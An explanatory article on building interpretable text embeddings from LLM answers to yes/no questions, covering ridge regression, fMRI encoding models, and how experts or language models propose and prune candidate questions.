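# Choosing the questions that define an interpretable representation

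## What does it mean to represent a text by its answers to questions?

A text embedding is a list of numbers representing a piece of text, which a computer can use to compare texts, group them or predict something from them. In older kinds, each number records how often one word occurs, so anyone can check what it means. Most recent embeddings come from neural networks trained on large amounts of text. They can pick up context that word counts miss, but researchers often call them black-box embeddings because their hundreds or thousands of dimensions have no stated meaning.

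Another way to turn a text into numbers is to record the answers to a fixed list of yes/no questions about it. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) built embeddings this way, using a large language model, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, to answer the questions. Each dimension of the embedding is the answer to one question in plain English, such as "Does the input mention time?" The choice of questions therefore determines what the embedding can express.

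### The answer vector

Take a text $x$ and a set $Q$ of $m$ yes/no questions $q_1, \dots, q_m$. The *answer vector* of $x$ is

$$v_Q(x) = (a_1(x), \dots, a_m(x)),$$

where $a_i(x)$ is 1 if the answer to $q_i$ is yes and 0 if it is no. The *answerer* is the person or model that supplies the answers. Stacking the answer vectors of many texts, one row per text and one column per question, gives the *answer matrix*. The *question pool* is the whole collection of candidate questions before any selection, and the *question set* is what selection leaves.

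This example uses two sentences and three questions. Text A is "At nine she ran for the last train." Text B is "It was midnight and I still didn't believe him."

| Question | Text A | Text B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text mention time? | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Does the text describe a physical action? | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Does the text express disbelief? | 0 | 1 | −0.3 |

The answer vectors are (1, 1, 0) for Text A and (1, 0, 1) for Text B. Suppose we want to predict how strongly a small region of a listener's brain responds to each sentence, and a regression has produced the (invented) weights in the last column. The prediction is the sum of the weights of the questions answered yes, which is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 for Text A and 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for Text B. The predictions differ by 1.1 because the action question raises Text A's by 0.8 and the disbelief question lowers Text B's by 0.3. The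 time question adds 0.5 to both, so it doesn't affect the difference.

A short list also discards a lot of information. "He swam across the lake at noon" has the same answers as Text A, (1, 1, 0), so their rows in the answer matrix are identical and no choice of weights can separate them. Three yes/no questions can distinguish at most 2³ = 8 kinds of text.

To answer the questions, Benara and colleagues averaged the answers of two fairly small open models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3 8B, so an entry can fall between 0 and 1 where the models disagree. Calling a model once per question per text takes a lot of compute. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) puts up to 20 questions into a single prompt and uses the replies to train an answerer that needs less compute. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*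 (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) follows this approach. For each question, a small trained model estimates the probability of a yes, and the entry is 1 if that probability exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold gives more yeses for the same texts and questions. All of these methods depend on the answerer being mostly right, which needs to be tested.

### The contrast with a black-box embedding

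*Connecting concepts in the brain by mapping cortical representations of semantic relations* takes the other approach. The study used word2vec, a model that learns its numbers by predicting which words occur near which, to convert every word of a set of spoken stories into 300 numbers. It then expressed the response at each point of the brain as a weighted sum of those numbers. If a point gets a large weight on dimension 212, researchers still have to find out what that dimension tracks. A large weight on "Does the sentence describe a physical action?" can be interpreted directly, provided the answers are correct. A reader can also see why two answer vectors are close by listing the questions on which they agree.

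When a text is represented by its answers to questions, each question describes what its dimension is supposed to record, whereas a learned dimension acquires a description only after analysis. This difference is narrower than the label "black box" suggests. *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* (Singh, Antonello and colleagues, 2025) applied that label to the language-model features with which it compared its own questions. The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase, reviewing the paper in *Open reviews* (2026), rightly objected that anyone can read every weight and activation in a language model and intervene on them, which nobody can do with the human minds that formulated the questions. Nor does a question's description explain how the answer was produced. The answerer is usually a language model, and in the system of Oda and colleagues it takes a black-box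 embedding of the text as its input.

### Brain imaging as the test bed

Much of the evidence about choosing questions comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into small volumes called voxels, about 100,000 in a typical dataset. An *encoding model* predicts each voxel's response from features of what the person sees or hears. Such models commonly work in two stages, which *Contrastive learning to fine-tune feature extraction models for the visual cortex* describes for vision. A predetermined procedure turns the stimulus into features, and then a linear regression for each voxel predicts its response from them. Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, treat every collection of features as a hypothesis about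 what the brain represents. If the features predict a voxel's response, then some of the information in them is also present in that voxel's activity.

Neuroscientists want readable features because a model that predicts the brain but is as hard to understand as the brain does little to explain it. When each feature is a question, its weight bears directly on a theory that people can state in words. For example, the weight on "Does the input mention time?" helps test the theory that some brain areas respond selectively to language about time.

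Benara and colleagues analysed fMRI recordings of three people who each listened to more than 20 hours of stories from podcasts. Part of the data comes from the public collection that LeBel, Wagner and colleagues (2023) describe in *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models*.

1. At each word of a story, the answerer takes the ten preceding words and answers every question about them.
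2. Interpolation converts these word-by-word answers to the time points at which the scanner took its images.
3. Blood oxygen lags behind neural activity by some seconds, so the model also receives delayed copies of every feature and fits a separate weight to each copy.
4. To save work, the regression predicts 100 summary components of the brain data instead of all the voxels, and the researchers then convert the predictions back to voxels.
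5. Two stories stay out of the fitting altogether. For each voxel, the correlation between the predicted and the measured response to these stories is the *test correlation*.

A correlation of 1 would mean that prediction and measurement rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 that they have no linear relation. Benara and colleagues report a low average of 0.116, but it includes voxels from all over the cortex, many of which may have little to do with language. As Dupré la Tour and colleagues explain, no encoding model can predict a voxel whose response doesn't repeat when the same stimulus repeats. *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (2024), which fits encoding models to language-model features, analyses only voxels with a correlation above 0.15, and finds many above 0.7. An average is therefore hard to interpret by itself, and comparing sets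 of features on the same voxels and stories is more informative.

### Ridge regression and the joint objective

Suppose first that the questions are given. Write $V$ for the answer matrix, $Y$ for the measured responses (one row per text, one column per output) and $\Theta$ for the weights. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

$$\lVert Y - V\Theta \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \Theta \rVert^2 .$$

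The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second penalizes large weights. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary least squares, and as $\lambda$ grows all the weights shrink towards zero. Researchers try several values of $\lambda$ and keep the one that predicts best on held-out portions of the training data. For any positive $\lambda$, the solution is $\Theta = (V^\top V + \lambda I)^{-1} V^\top Y$, which a computer evaluates quickly.

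The penalty guards against overfitting, where the weights fit noise in the training data. It also helps with correlated predictors, which is the second reason *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* gives for using a form of it. This matters here because questions in plain English overlap a great deal. Suppose two questions have identical answers on every text, and a combined weight of $w$ predicts best. Under least squares, weights of $w/2$ and $w/2$ fit exactly as well as $100w$ and $-99w$. Ridge gives the two questions equal weights, because that makes the sum of squares smallest. Each question then looks half as important as it would alone. In the list of 29 questions that Benara and colleagues print, "Does the sentence mention a specific location or place?" and "Does the sentence reference a specific location or place?" come last, with importances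 of 0.547 and 0.545 relative to the top question. Sharing the weight would produce this pattern, though the list alone cannot prove that it did.

Now let the questions vary too. If $\mathcal{Q}$ is the space of all yes/no questions, the problem that Benara and colleagues pose is to find

$$Q^* = \underset{Q \subset \mathcal{Q},\ |Q| = m}{\operatorname{argmin}} \left[ \min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert y_i - \Theta^\top v_Q(x_i) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \Theta \rVert^2 \right].$$

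(Their printed formula omits the squares and uses one letter for both the number of questions and the number of outputs. The version here is the standard ridge problem.) The inner minimum is the regression just described. The outer minimum is over sets of questions, each judged by the best regression that can be built on it. For document retrieval, Benara and colleagues replace the ridge regression with one learned multiplier per question, chosen to bring each query close to its matching document.

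Fitting the representation means searching over questions, since the meaning of a dimension changes only when the wording of its question changes. A conventional embedding model learns by adjusting its internal weights, often many millions of them, until its vectors serve some goal. Here the language model stays fixed, and the researcher needs no access to its internals. The weights in $\Theta$ belong to the prediction made from the answer vectors, and the formula determines them once the questions are fixed. Even when researchers train a more efficient model to answer the questions, they train it to reproduce answers to questions that somebody has already written.

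### Why the outer search is hard

A neural network can be trained by adjusting its weights in tiny steps, using derivatives to find the direction that reduces the error. Questions can't be adjusted this way, because there is nothing halfway between "Does the text mention time?" and "Does the text mention money?", and no derivative that points from a mediocre question to a better one. The only way to find out how much a new question helps is to answer it for every text and refit the regression. The training stories of Benara and colleagues contain about 154,000 ten-word stretches, so each additional question requires that many answers, and a pool of 674 questions requires more than 100 million.

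The space $\mathcal{Q}$ also has no clear boundary, which Benara and colleagues give as a separate difficulty. It is unclear how long a question may be, whether "Is the speaker sad, and is there a dog?" counts as one question or two, and whether "Would a tired listener enjoy this?" is definite enough to have an answer. Without a rule that settles such cases, there is no complete list of questions to search, and nobody can show that a given set is the best one. Fixing the list in advance helps only partly, because a pool of 674 questions contains more than 10⁵⁰ different sets of 29, too many to check one by one.

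### Proposing, then pruning

Researchers therefore replace the joint problem with two easier ones. People or language models first propose a pool of questions, and a statistical or semantic procedure then prunes it. Benara and colleagues obtained 674 candidates from GPT-4 with six different prompts and cut them to 29 with the elastic net, a relative of ridge regression that sets many weights to exactly zero. Singh and colleagues wrote examples by hand, had GPT-4 add to them to make 606 candidates, and kept 35 by stability selection, which favours features that are chosen consistently over repeated rounds of selection. A language model can also prune the list without regression by picking the questions relevant to a task.

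The joint objective gives no reason to stop at 29 or 35 questions. An extra question can never raise the minimum, because the regression can give it a weight of zero. The reasons to keep the set small are practical, since fewer questions cost less to answer, reduce the risk of overfitting and are easier for people to read.

Splitting the problem makes it tractable but gives up any guarantee of finding the best set of questions, and Benara and colleagues call their approach a heuristic first step. They suggest linking the two stages more closely by having a language model look at the texts with the largest prediction errors and write new questions about them. Without this kind of feedback, pruning can only delete columns of the answer matrix. In the example above, "Does the text mention a vehicle?" would separate the woman running for her train from the man swimming across his lake, but pruning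 can't add that question if it wasn't already in the pool.

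## How do people write candidate questions, and what do they leave out?

Pruning can't add questions, so the purposes and habits of whoever writes the candidate questions carry over into the representation. People wrote such lists long before language models could answer them. Some lists come from theories about word meaning, some from one expert's knowledge of one task, and some from a profession's existing vocabulary.

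### Attributes for any noun

Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues (2009), in *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, wanted to tell from a brain scan which noun a person was thinking about, even if they had no earlier scans for that noun. They described 60 concrete nouns, such as "bear", "truck" and "celery", by the answers to 218 questions, including "Is it manmade?" and "Can you hold it?" They chose the questions to reflect psychologists' conjectures about how the brain encodes meaning, and many concern an object's size, shape, surface or typical use. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, answered every question about every noun on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), which required at least 13,080 judgements.

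Unlike an encoding model, which predicts the scan, the ridge regression here predicts the 218 answers from the scan. The program then picks the noun whose actual answers are closest to the prediction. In the main test, the researchers left out two nouns, fitted the regression to the other 58, and checked whether the program could match each left-out scan to the correct noun of the two. Guessing would succeed half the time. Accuracy averaged 80.9% across nine participants with the human answers, and 69.7% with counts of how often each noun appears alongside 5,000 frequent words. The counts did worse for every participant.

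This is good evidence that a few hundred well-chosen questions can capture more of what matters than thousands of features that nobody chose. But the difference may also reflect the source of the values, since the answers to the questions came from people's judgements and the features came from word counts. The experiment also suited the questions, because participants saw a line drawing with each word and the researchers asked them to think for several seconds about the object's properties, which are roughly what the questions cover. The advantage was smaller in a harder test, where the program had to name the exact noun out of 941. It succeeded in 26 of 540 attempts with the human answers and 22 with the word counts, when chance would give less than one.

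Three of the same researchers also worked on a later study of timing, *Tracking neural coding of perceptual and semantic features of concrete nouns* (Sudre, Pomerleau and colleagues, 2012). The team used magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields that neural activity produces, to follow the half second in which the brain takes in a concrete noun. They could decode perceptual features earlier than semantic ones. They also decoded features related to animacy, size and manipulability consistently across participants, so brain activity reflects at least some of the properties that people readily ask about.

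Binder, Conant and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a Brain-Based Componential Semantic Representation*, chose their attributes on neurobiological grounds, citing evidence that people represent concepts partly in the perception and action systems through which they acquired them. Mechanical Turk workers again supplied the ratings, which cover 535 English words on 65 attributes. The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Brain-Based Semantic Representations* page offers the ratings for download and lists every query the raters saw.

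Both sets of questions describe individual words, so they miss meaning that depends on how words are combined. "The dog chased the horse" and "The horse chased the dog" contain the same nouns, so averaging the nouns' ratings produces the same numbers for both. Researchers can't simply ask these questions about whole sentences either, because "Can you hold it?" has no sensible answer for "He promised he would write." Other omissions follow from how the researchers chose the attributes. Neither procedure can find a dimension along which the brain might sort language if no psychologist has proposed it and no neuroscientist has tied it to a known system.

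### One radiologist, 105 questions

An expert who knows what the representation is for can write much more specific questions. In *CHiLL*, McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023) asked their radiologist co-author which yes/no questions would help sort free-text chest X-ray reports under 12 labels, such as pneumonia, fracture and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). The radiologist came up with 105. Some make sense to anyone ("Does this patient have an enlarged heart?"), but others need training, such as those about Kerley B lines or a stag's antler sign. A list of general attributes would be unlikely to include the last two.

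Flan-T5 answered the questions. It is an open language model small enough to run on a single graphics card, so patient records didn't have to leave the institution. The entry for each question is the probability the model assigned to "yes" divided by the total probability it assigned to "yes" and "no". A linear model combines the 105 entries to predict each label.

To check the answers, the radiologist who had just written the 105 questions marked which features applied in 50 reports, and noticed many features missing from the list that would probably have improved the predictions. This is the most direct evidence here of what an expert leaves out, even when writing about a familiar kind of document. The expected improvement is the radiologist's judgement and wasn't measured, but another result also suggests that more questions would help. When McInerney and colleagues removed questions at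 random from the fitted model, the shape of the decline suggested that performance hadn't levelled off at 105.

Other omissions result from the task. The radiologist wrote questions to separate 12 diagnostic labels, and so had no reason to ask how confident the report sounds or whether it compares the image with an earlier one. For another purpose, such as finding patients whose condition is changing, that comparison could matter more than any of the signs.

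The 105 questions predicted the labels less well than either a model using the frequencies of 30,000 words or a fine-tuned neural network. Part of the gap arises because a program extracted the labels from the report's wording, which gives word counts an unusual advantage. When McInerney and colleagues limited the word model to 100 words, the questions did better than that model.

They also warn that someone writing questions with an outcome in mind can end up restating the outcome. If the task is to predict whether a patient will die in hospital, "Is the patient at risk of death?" will probably predict very well, but a yes doesn't tell the reader what in the notes led to it. They recommend questions that correlate with the outcome but differ from it, and whose answers a reader can verify in the record. A reader can probably verify that a patient has an enlarged heart, but not that the patient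 is at risk of death, because that is itself a prediction.

### Borrowing a profession's vocabulary

Medicine has built up lists of diagnoses over decades, and a researcher can turn an entry into a question with almost no writing. Hospitals record diagnoses using codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). For a second group of tasks, which used hospital notes to predict readmission within 30 days, death in hospital and various conditions, McInerney and colleagues took the ten most common ICD codes in their training data and put each code's description into the question "Does this mean the patient has …?" Adding more codes made no appreciable difference in preliminary experiments.

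Performance improved to varying degrees on all the hospital tasks when the researchers added two questions of their own, whether the patient had a chronic illness and whether the condition was life-threatening. Each code names a particular diagnosis, but many diagnoses are chronic or dangerous, so the best ten codes can still miss these shared traits. The improvement in predicting deaths deserves some suspicion, since "life-threatening" comes close to the trap that the researchers describe. The readmission result is more convincing because the question about chronic illness was among those that most strongly raised the predicted risk, as a doctor would expect.

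*QIME* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), later retitled *Asking the right questions*, used a far larger vocabulary, the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS). UMLS combines many biomedical terminologies in one ontology, an organised inventory of a field's concepts. The procedure sorts biomedical texts into clusters and identifies the medical concepts that characterise each one. People supplied these concepts, but a language model writes the questions. It receives descriptions of a cluster's concepts, along with texts from inside and outside the cluster, and writes ten yes/no questions intended to separate the two groups of texts.

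Either a small trained classifier answers each question, or the program compares the text with all the questions and counts the most similar ones as yes.

To find out what the ontology contributes, Tang and colleagues generated a second set of questions without it and kept everything else the same. They tested both sets on 12 collections of biomedical texts with both ways of answering, and the questions grounded in UMLS scored higher in 23 of the 24 comparisons. With a version of the similarity method that avoids picking near-duplicate questions, grounding raised the score for judging sentence similarity from 74.3 to 79.7 and the average for document retrieval from 37.7 to 41.1. The average for clustering rose only from 44.0 to 44.9. Most of the performance remains without the ontology, presumably because the language model had learned a lot of medicine from its training data.

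The vocabulary does change how specific the questions are. Tang and colleagues give the example of a lung cancer patient with chest pain, in whom a CT scan ruled out a heart attack and revealed that the cancer had spread. For this text, the general-purpose method of Sun, Huang and colleagues ranked "Does the article discuss medical conditions or treatments?" first, though the answer is yes for nearly every text in a medical collection. The top two questions from the grounded set concerned pain control in cancer patients and the use of CT to diagnose heart conditions. The third, "Is there evidence of a bacterial infection affecting heart valves or cardiac tissue?", is also precise and close to the text's subject, but the case as Tang and colleagues summarise it involves no infection.

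Some of the omissions are deliberate. The instructions to the language model rule out what Tang and colleagues call meta-level questions, such as whether an article reports the results of a clinical trial. This keeps the questions on diseases, drugs and genes, but a doctor deciding how far to trust an article would want to know whether it reports trial results. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians, researchers and policy analysts may need different representations, and that an incomplete or outdated inventory limits the questions in a fast-moving field. For example, a new disease is missing from the inventory until someone adds it.

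### Can experts tell which questions matter?

Writing a question is a different skill from judging whether it will be useful. Singh and colleagues tested that judgment with an anonymous survey sent to four mailing lists for researchers. Twelve people responded. They saw the 35 questions selected for the team's brain-prediction model and rated how important each one was for predicting brain responses to language, from "not at all important" to "extremely important". The team then compared the ranking by average rating with a ranking by how well each question predicted brain responses on its own.

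The correlation between the two rankings was 0.31 (p = 0.071). If experts' ratings were unrelated to predictive performance, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about 7% of the time. Singh and colleagues call the result "somewhat significant", though it misses the usual 5% threshold. With 35 questions, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.58, so the experts' ratings could be unrelated to predictive performance or a fairly good guide to it.

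The figure could also understate what experts know. Averages over 12 people are noisy, and noise in either ranking pulls a correlation towards zero. In addition, all 35 questions had already proved useful for prediction, so the differences between them were probably small and easy to get wrong. The same experts might have separated good questions from bad ones quite well in the full pool of 606.

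The individual disagreements are more informative than the correlation. Many of the questions that experts rated highest were about visual and spatial matters. Two others, one about technical vocabulary and one about cultural references, predicted considerably better than they expected. Singh and colleagues suggest that experts underrated such questions because the questions are abstract and match no well-known theory of how the cortex is organised. If so, a list based on existing theories, like Binder and colleagues' list, would probably miss them too. But the survey can't establish this, because respondents rated questions they were given and didn't write their own. To learn what experts omit, researchers would have to collect experts' own questions first and then look for useful ones that are missing.

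The radiologist did rather better at a similar exercise, marking which of the 105 questions should support each X-ray label before seeing any fitted weights. On average over the 12 labels, a question marked as relevant had a higher weight than an unmarked one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement was better than chance for ten labels and clearly worse than chance for one, lung opacity. Radiologists have an advantage over neuroscientists in this exercise because they wrote the reports and so decided which signs go with which diagnoses, whereas neuroscientists don't decide how the cortex responds.

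### Is it worth asking people?

The best argument for questions written by people is that they can come from a theory stated in advance. If a theory holds that a brain area responds to places, and the question about places predicts nothing there, that result counts against the theory. A question chosen only because it predicted well can't provide this kind of test.

The other usual argument for having experts write the questions is accountability. In the X-ray work, one question was about apical lucency, a sign of air around the lung. Such air can cause atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, so a yes should have made the atelectasis label more likely, but the fitted weight made it less likely. McInerney and colleagues suspect that radiologists who find the air, which is an emergency, often don't go on to look for the collapse or mention it. In another case, the model predicted fluid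 in the lungs (edema) where the automatic label had none, and the radiologist reviewed the questions behind the prediction and concluded that the model was right. Both findings depended on an expert who knew what the answers should imply, but not on the expert having written the questions. A radiologist could have checked a machine-written list in the same way. Accountability is therefore a stronger reason to have experts review a question set than to have them write it.

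Language models have removed much of the cost of answering questions, which once meant paying people for thousands of judgements, but the cost of writing them remains. The 105 questions serve one kind of report, and a set for pathology reports or court judgments would need another specialist. A single author brings personal habits as well as those of the profession. The profession's habits are harder to correct because the people checking the list share them. Studies of word meaning, for example, have relied heavily on concrete nouns, which suit questions about size and graspability, although much of the vocabulary is abstract.

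Some of these gaps are avoidable. The radiologist wrote from general knowledge and discovered the gaps only by reading reports, so experts could read a sample of the texts before they write, and again after they have seen where the predictions fail. This would take a few hours of a specialist's time. It wouldn't help with questions like the one on technical terminology, which experts can understand and still consider unimportant. Those questions need an author with less of a stake in the field's theories, or a pool of questions large enough that nobody has to consider every question important.

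## How do language models propose candidate questions?

A language model can write several hundred questions in a few minutes, so a pool can include many that an expert would never have thought worth writing down. The questions it writes depend on what researchers give it. They can describe the task, add sample texts, or show it texts for which the current questions give poor predictions. They can also use a numerical method to find a pattern across all the texts, and use the language model only to put that pattern into words.

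### Six prompts for 674 questions

Benara and colleagues generated their pool of questions with six prompts to GPT-4. In the most general, they asked for 500 varied questions for classifying any input by its meaning, and gave some examples to imitate. Two more prompts, for 100 and 200 questions, used almost the same words but specified sentences from a first-person story, which is what the people in the scanner heard. In the fourth, they gave no examples and told GPT-4 to use knowledge from neuroscience and psychology to write 100 questions about properties of a sentence that might help predict brain activity.

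The fifth prompt included real sentences from the stories and a list of questions already asked. GPT-4 had to write 100 more specific questions about properties that several of the sentences shared, without repeating the list. The last prompt was a one-line request for more diverse questions that might apply to a single sentence of such a story. Some questions also imitate short explanations, from earlier research, of what single voxels respond to.

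Most of the resulting questions could apply to any story. The 29 that remained after pruning include "Does the sentence include a conditional clause?" and "Is the sentence a command?" The one with the largest average weight is "Is the sentence expressing skepticism or disbelief towards something or someone?" None of the 29 refers to anything specific to these podcasts, even though GPT-4 had seen sentences from them.

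The instruction to avoid overlap had limited effect, and three of the 29 questions are about dialogue. GPT-4 could easily repeat itself because only the fifth prompt listed the questions already asked. GPT-4 also wrote fewer questions than requested, as the first three prompts specified 800 in total and contributed 376 to the pool.

Benara and colleagues measured what the later prompts added by fitting the brain-prediction model to three pools of increasing size:

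| Prompts | Questions | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average test correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 376 | 0.081 | 0.120 | 0.132 | 0.111 |
| 1–5 | 518 | 0.089 | 0.118 | 0.137 | 0.115 |
| 1–6 | 674 | 0.084 | 0.124 | 0.141 | 0.116 |

The three most generic prompts already reached 96% of the final average. Adding the neuroscience prompt and the sample sentences improved prediction for two of the three people. Adding the sixth prompt also improved prediction for two people, but not the same two. When Mistral-7B alone answered the questions, the sixth prompt lowered the average from 0.108 to 0.105.

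These differences are too small and inconsistent to recommend one prompt over another. The comparison also added the neuroscience prompt, the sample sentences and 142 extra questions all at once, so their separate effects are unknown. Still, it's clear that telling GPT-4 to think about neuroscience didn't transform the pool of questions. This isn't very surprising, since the same model wrote them all.

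### Writing questions about the errors

GPT-4 wrote the pool before anyone had fitted a model to it, so it had no information about where the questions fail. Benara and colleagues suggest a loop that would supply this information:

1. Fit a model to the answers to the current questions.
2. Find the texts with the largest prediction errors.
3. Have a language model summarise those texts and write new questions about them.
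4. Answer the new questions for every text, refit the model and repeat.

They proposed this loop but report no run of it, and their discussion treats learning from errors as future work.

In the earlier example, the sentences about the woman running for her train and the man swimming across his lake have identical answer vectors, so the model predicts 1.3 for both. Suppose the measured responses are 1.6 and 1.0, which leaves errors of +0.3 and −0.3. A language model given both sentences and their errors might suggest the missing question about a vehicle. The answer is 1 for the sentence with the positive error and 0 for the one with the negative error, so refitting the model with this question can remove both errors.

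Benara and colleagues compare the loop to gradient boosting, a standard method that builds a predictor out of many simple ones, fitting each new one to the errors that remain. The gain from a new question has an exact formula when the regression is ordinary least squares. Let $r$ be the list of current errors, one per text, and let $\tilde a$ be the part of the new question's answers that no weighted sum of the existing answers can reproduce. Adding the question and refitting reduces the squared error on the training texts by

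$$\frac{(\tilde a^\top r)^2}{\tilde a^\top \tilde a}.$$

A question therefore helps only if its answers are related to the remaining errors. If the existing answers already determine the new ones, $\tilde a$ is zero and the question adds nothing, even if it sounds relevant.

A boosting algorithm can calculate how well each candidate predictor fits the errors on every text, whereas a language model reads a few texts and guesses which questions would fit the errors. Brain data make guessing harder because many large errors are noise. If a listener's attention wandered during a sentence, a language model can still write a plausible question about that sentence, but the question won't predict anything.

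### A loop that researchers have run

*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Text Bottleneck Model, which predicts labels such as a review's star rating. The system starts with no questions, and GPT-4 adds one at a time. Each question has a set of permitted answers, and each answer has a numerical score. For example, the answer to "What does the review say about the build quality of the product?" scores +1 for praise, −1 for criticism, and 0 if the review is unclear or doesn't mention build quality.

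Suppose the system already has questions about a restaurant's food and atmosphere. One review praises both but complains about the limited menu, and gives three stars. Another praises the food, the atmosphere and the choice of dishes, and gives five. Both reviews score (+1, +1) on these questions, but a question about menu variety would separate them.

Ludan and colleagues' program finds the ten nearest neighbours of each training text according to the current scores, and picks 20 texts from the neighbourhoods with the highest average error. GPT-4 receives these texts with their correct labels, a description of the task, three sample questions from other tasks, and the questions already accepted or rejected. It writes a new question, and a further prompt repairs faults such as leading wording or overlapping answers. The program then refits the model with the new question, and keeps the question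 only if predictions improve by more than a set threshold on a random sample of 100 training texts. The researchers ran 30 rounds for each task.

The system was tested on 12 tasks, generally with 250 training texts each. On three sentiment classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, its accuracy averaged 89.6%, compared with 90.0% for a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on the same task. The gap was wider on six tasks outside sentiment, where the system averaged 74.5% and the fine-tuned model averaged 82.3%. It was widest for detecting fake news, where the system scored 75.5% and the fine-tuned model scored 95.0%.

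The fake-news questions suggest why. The system had accepted questions about misleading information, misleading language, non-credible sources and unverified sources, and had rejected one about misleading headlines. GPT-4 next proposed a question about misleading information in the title, although it had just received the rejected questions and an instruction to avoid similar ones. The sample articles were short news reports on subjects such as a bank's profits and a bankruptcy, and they contained little to show whether they were true, so GPT-4 probably fell back on common ideas about fake news.

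Three of the researchers judged the questions for six of the tasks and considered 25% redundant and 1% irrelevant. They found that another 15% leaked the label, meaning that answering the question amounts to doing the original task. McInerney and colleagues warned people who write questions not to restate the outcome, but the loop tends to accept such questions because it tests only whether a new question improves prediction. In five repeated runs on restaurant reviews, most runs found questions about food, service and the menu, but the two with the smallest errors both included leaky questions, such as one about the restaurant's overall quality. Leakage is less of a risk with brain data, because a voxel's response has no everyday name that a question could repeat.

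When Ludan and colleagues used only 50 training reviews, performance on new reviews improved as they added questions, up to about five, and then declined. They partly blame overly specific questions, such as whether the menu misrepresents the food. That question appeared in none of the five runs with 250 reviews. In *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification*, Zheng, Liu and Chen (2026) avoid fitting weights when labels are this scarce, and instead predict from the similarity between a text and each concept.

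The loop also requires a lot of computation. *ClinStructor* (2025) criticises this and the small datasets, and instead extracts all its features in a single step, which saves computation but loses the information from errors. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) keep the loop but have a small language model generate the concept labels, which reduces computation and avoids the need for human labels or annotations from a large model.

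### Replacing one question at a time

A Text Bottleneck Model never removes a question after accepting it, even if a later one makes it unnecessary. BC-LLM, described in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024), instead keeps the number of questions fixed, often at about five, and repeatedly tries to replace each one.

The program first has a language model extract short phrases from every text, such as "diabetes" from a hospital note. To replace a question, the program removes it and fits a regression on a random part of the data, such as half, to find which phrases best predict the label when added to the remaining questions. The language model sees these phrases, but not the individual texts, and proposes several replacement questions. For example, given "chronic kidney disease" and "acute kidney injury", it might write "Does the patient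 have a history of kidney disease?"

The other half of the data then decides. In the simplest version, with a single candidate, the program accepts the new set $Q'$ in place of the old set $Q$ with probability

$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y_{\text{other}} \mid y_{\text{half}}, Q')}{p(y_{\text{other}} \mid y_{\text{half}}, Q)}\right\}.$$

Each $p$ is the probability that a model fitted to the first half of the data assigns to the true labels in the other half. If the new set of questions makes those labels more probable, the program always accepts it. If it makes each of 400 labels 0.1% less probable, the ratio is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.67, so the program still usually accepts it. If it makes each label 1% less probable, the ratio drops to about 0.02, and the program rarely accepts it. The program therefore often replaces a question with one that predicts the labels about equally well.

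Splitting the data is a compromise between showing the language model none of it and showing it all. With no data, most of the model's proposals would be irrelevant and the search would be slow. With all the data, none would remain for an independent check, and the formula would accept every proposal.

With five questions and five rounds of replacement, the procedure produces 25 sets. In Bayesian terms, these are samples from a distribution over question sets, and the share of sets that contain a question indicates how strongly the data support it. When Feng and colleagues predicted which heart-failure patients would return to hospital, a history of drug use appeared in 76% of the sets, hypertension in 47%, and being stable at discharge in 12%. A single list of questions would not show these differences. Feng and colleagues also prove that, under technical conditions, the procedure converges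 on the best-predicting sets as the amount of data approaches infinity, even if the language model's proposals are inconsistent. This guarantee does not extend to questions that the language model would never propose.

To test whether BC-LLM finds the right questions, Feng and colleagues simulated an outcome for real hospital notes from five known facts about each patient: whether they drank, smoked, used recreational drugs, were unemployed or were retired. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted as well as a model given the five correct questions. It did not settle on one wording of the smoking question, which is appropriate because the different wordings get nearly the same answers.

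### Finding a pattern first and wording it afterwards

In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) use predicates such as "discusses the U.S. Election", which work like yes/no questions. Searching over separate predicates is difficult, so they search for a vector and then turn it into words.

Their method temporarily replaces the yes/no answer for a text $x$ with the product $\tilde\phi \cdot e_x$, where $e_x$ is a black-box embedding of the text and $\tilde\phi$ is an adjustable vector with the same number of dimensions. The product is high when the embedding points in the direction of $\tilde\phi$. Because $\tilde\phi$ can vary continuously, gradient methods can find the direction that best fits the data.

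A language model then reads a sample of texts sorted by this score and proposes predicates that describe the high-scoring texts. The program evaluates each proposed predicate on the texts and keeps the ones whose answers correlate best with the score. It then improves the set by repeatedly removing the least useful predicate, finding a new direction given the remaining predicates, and expressing that direction as a new predicate.

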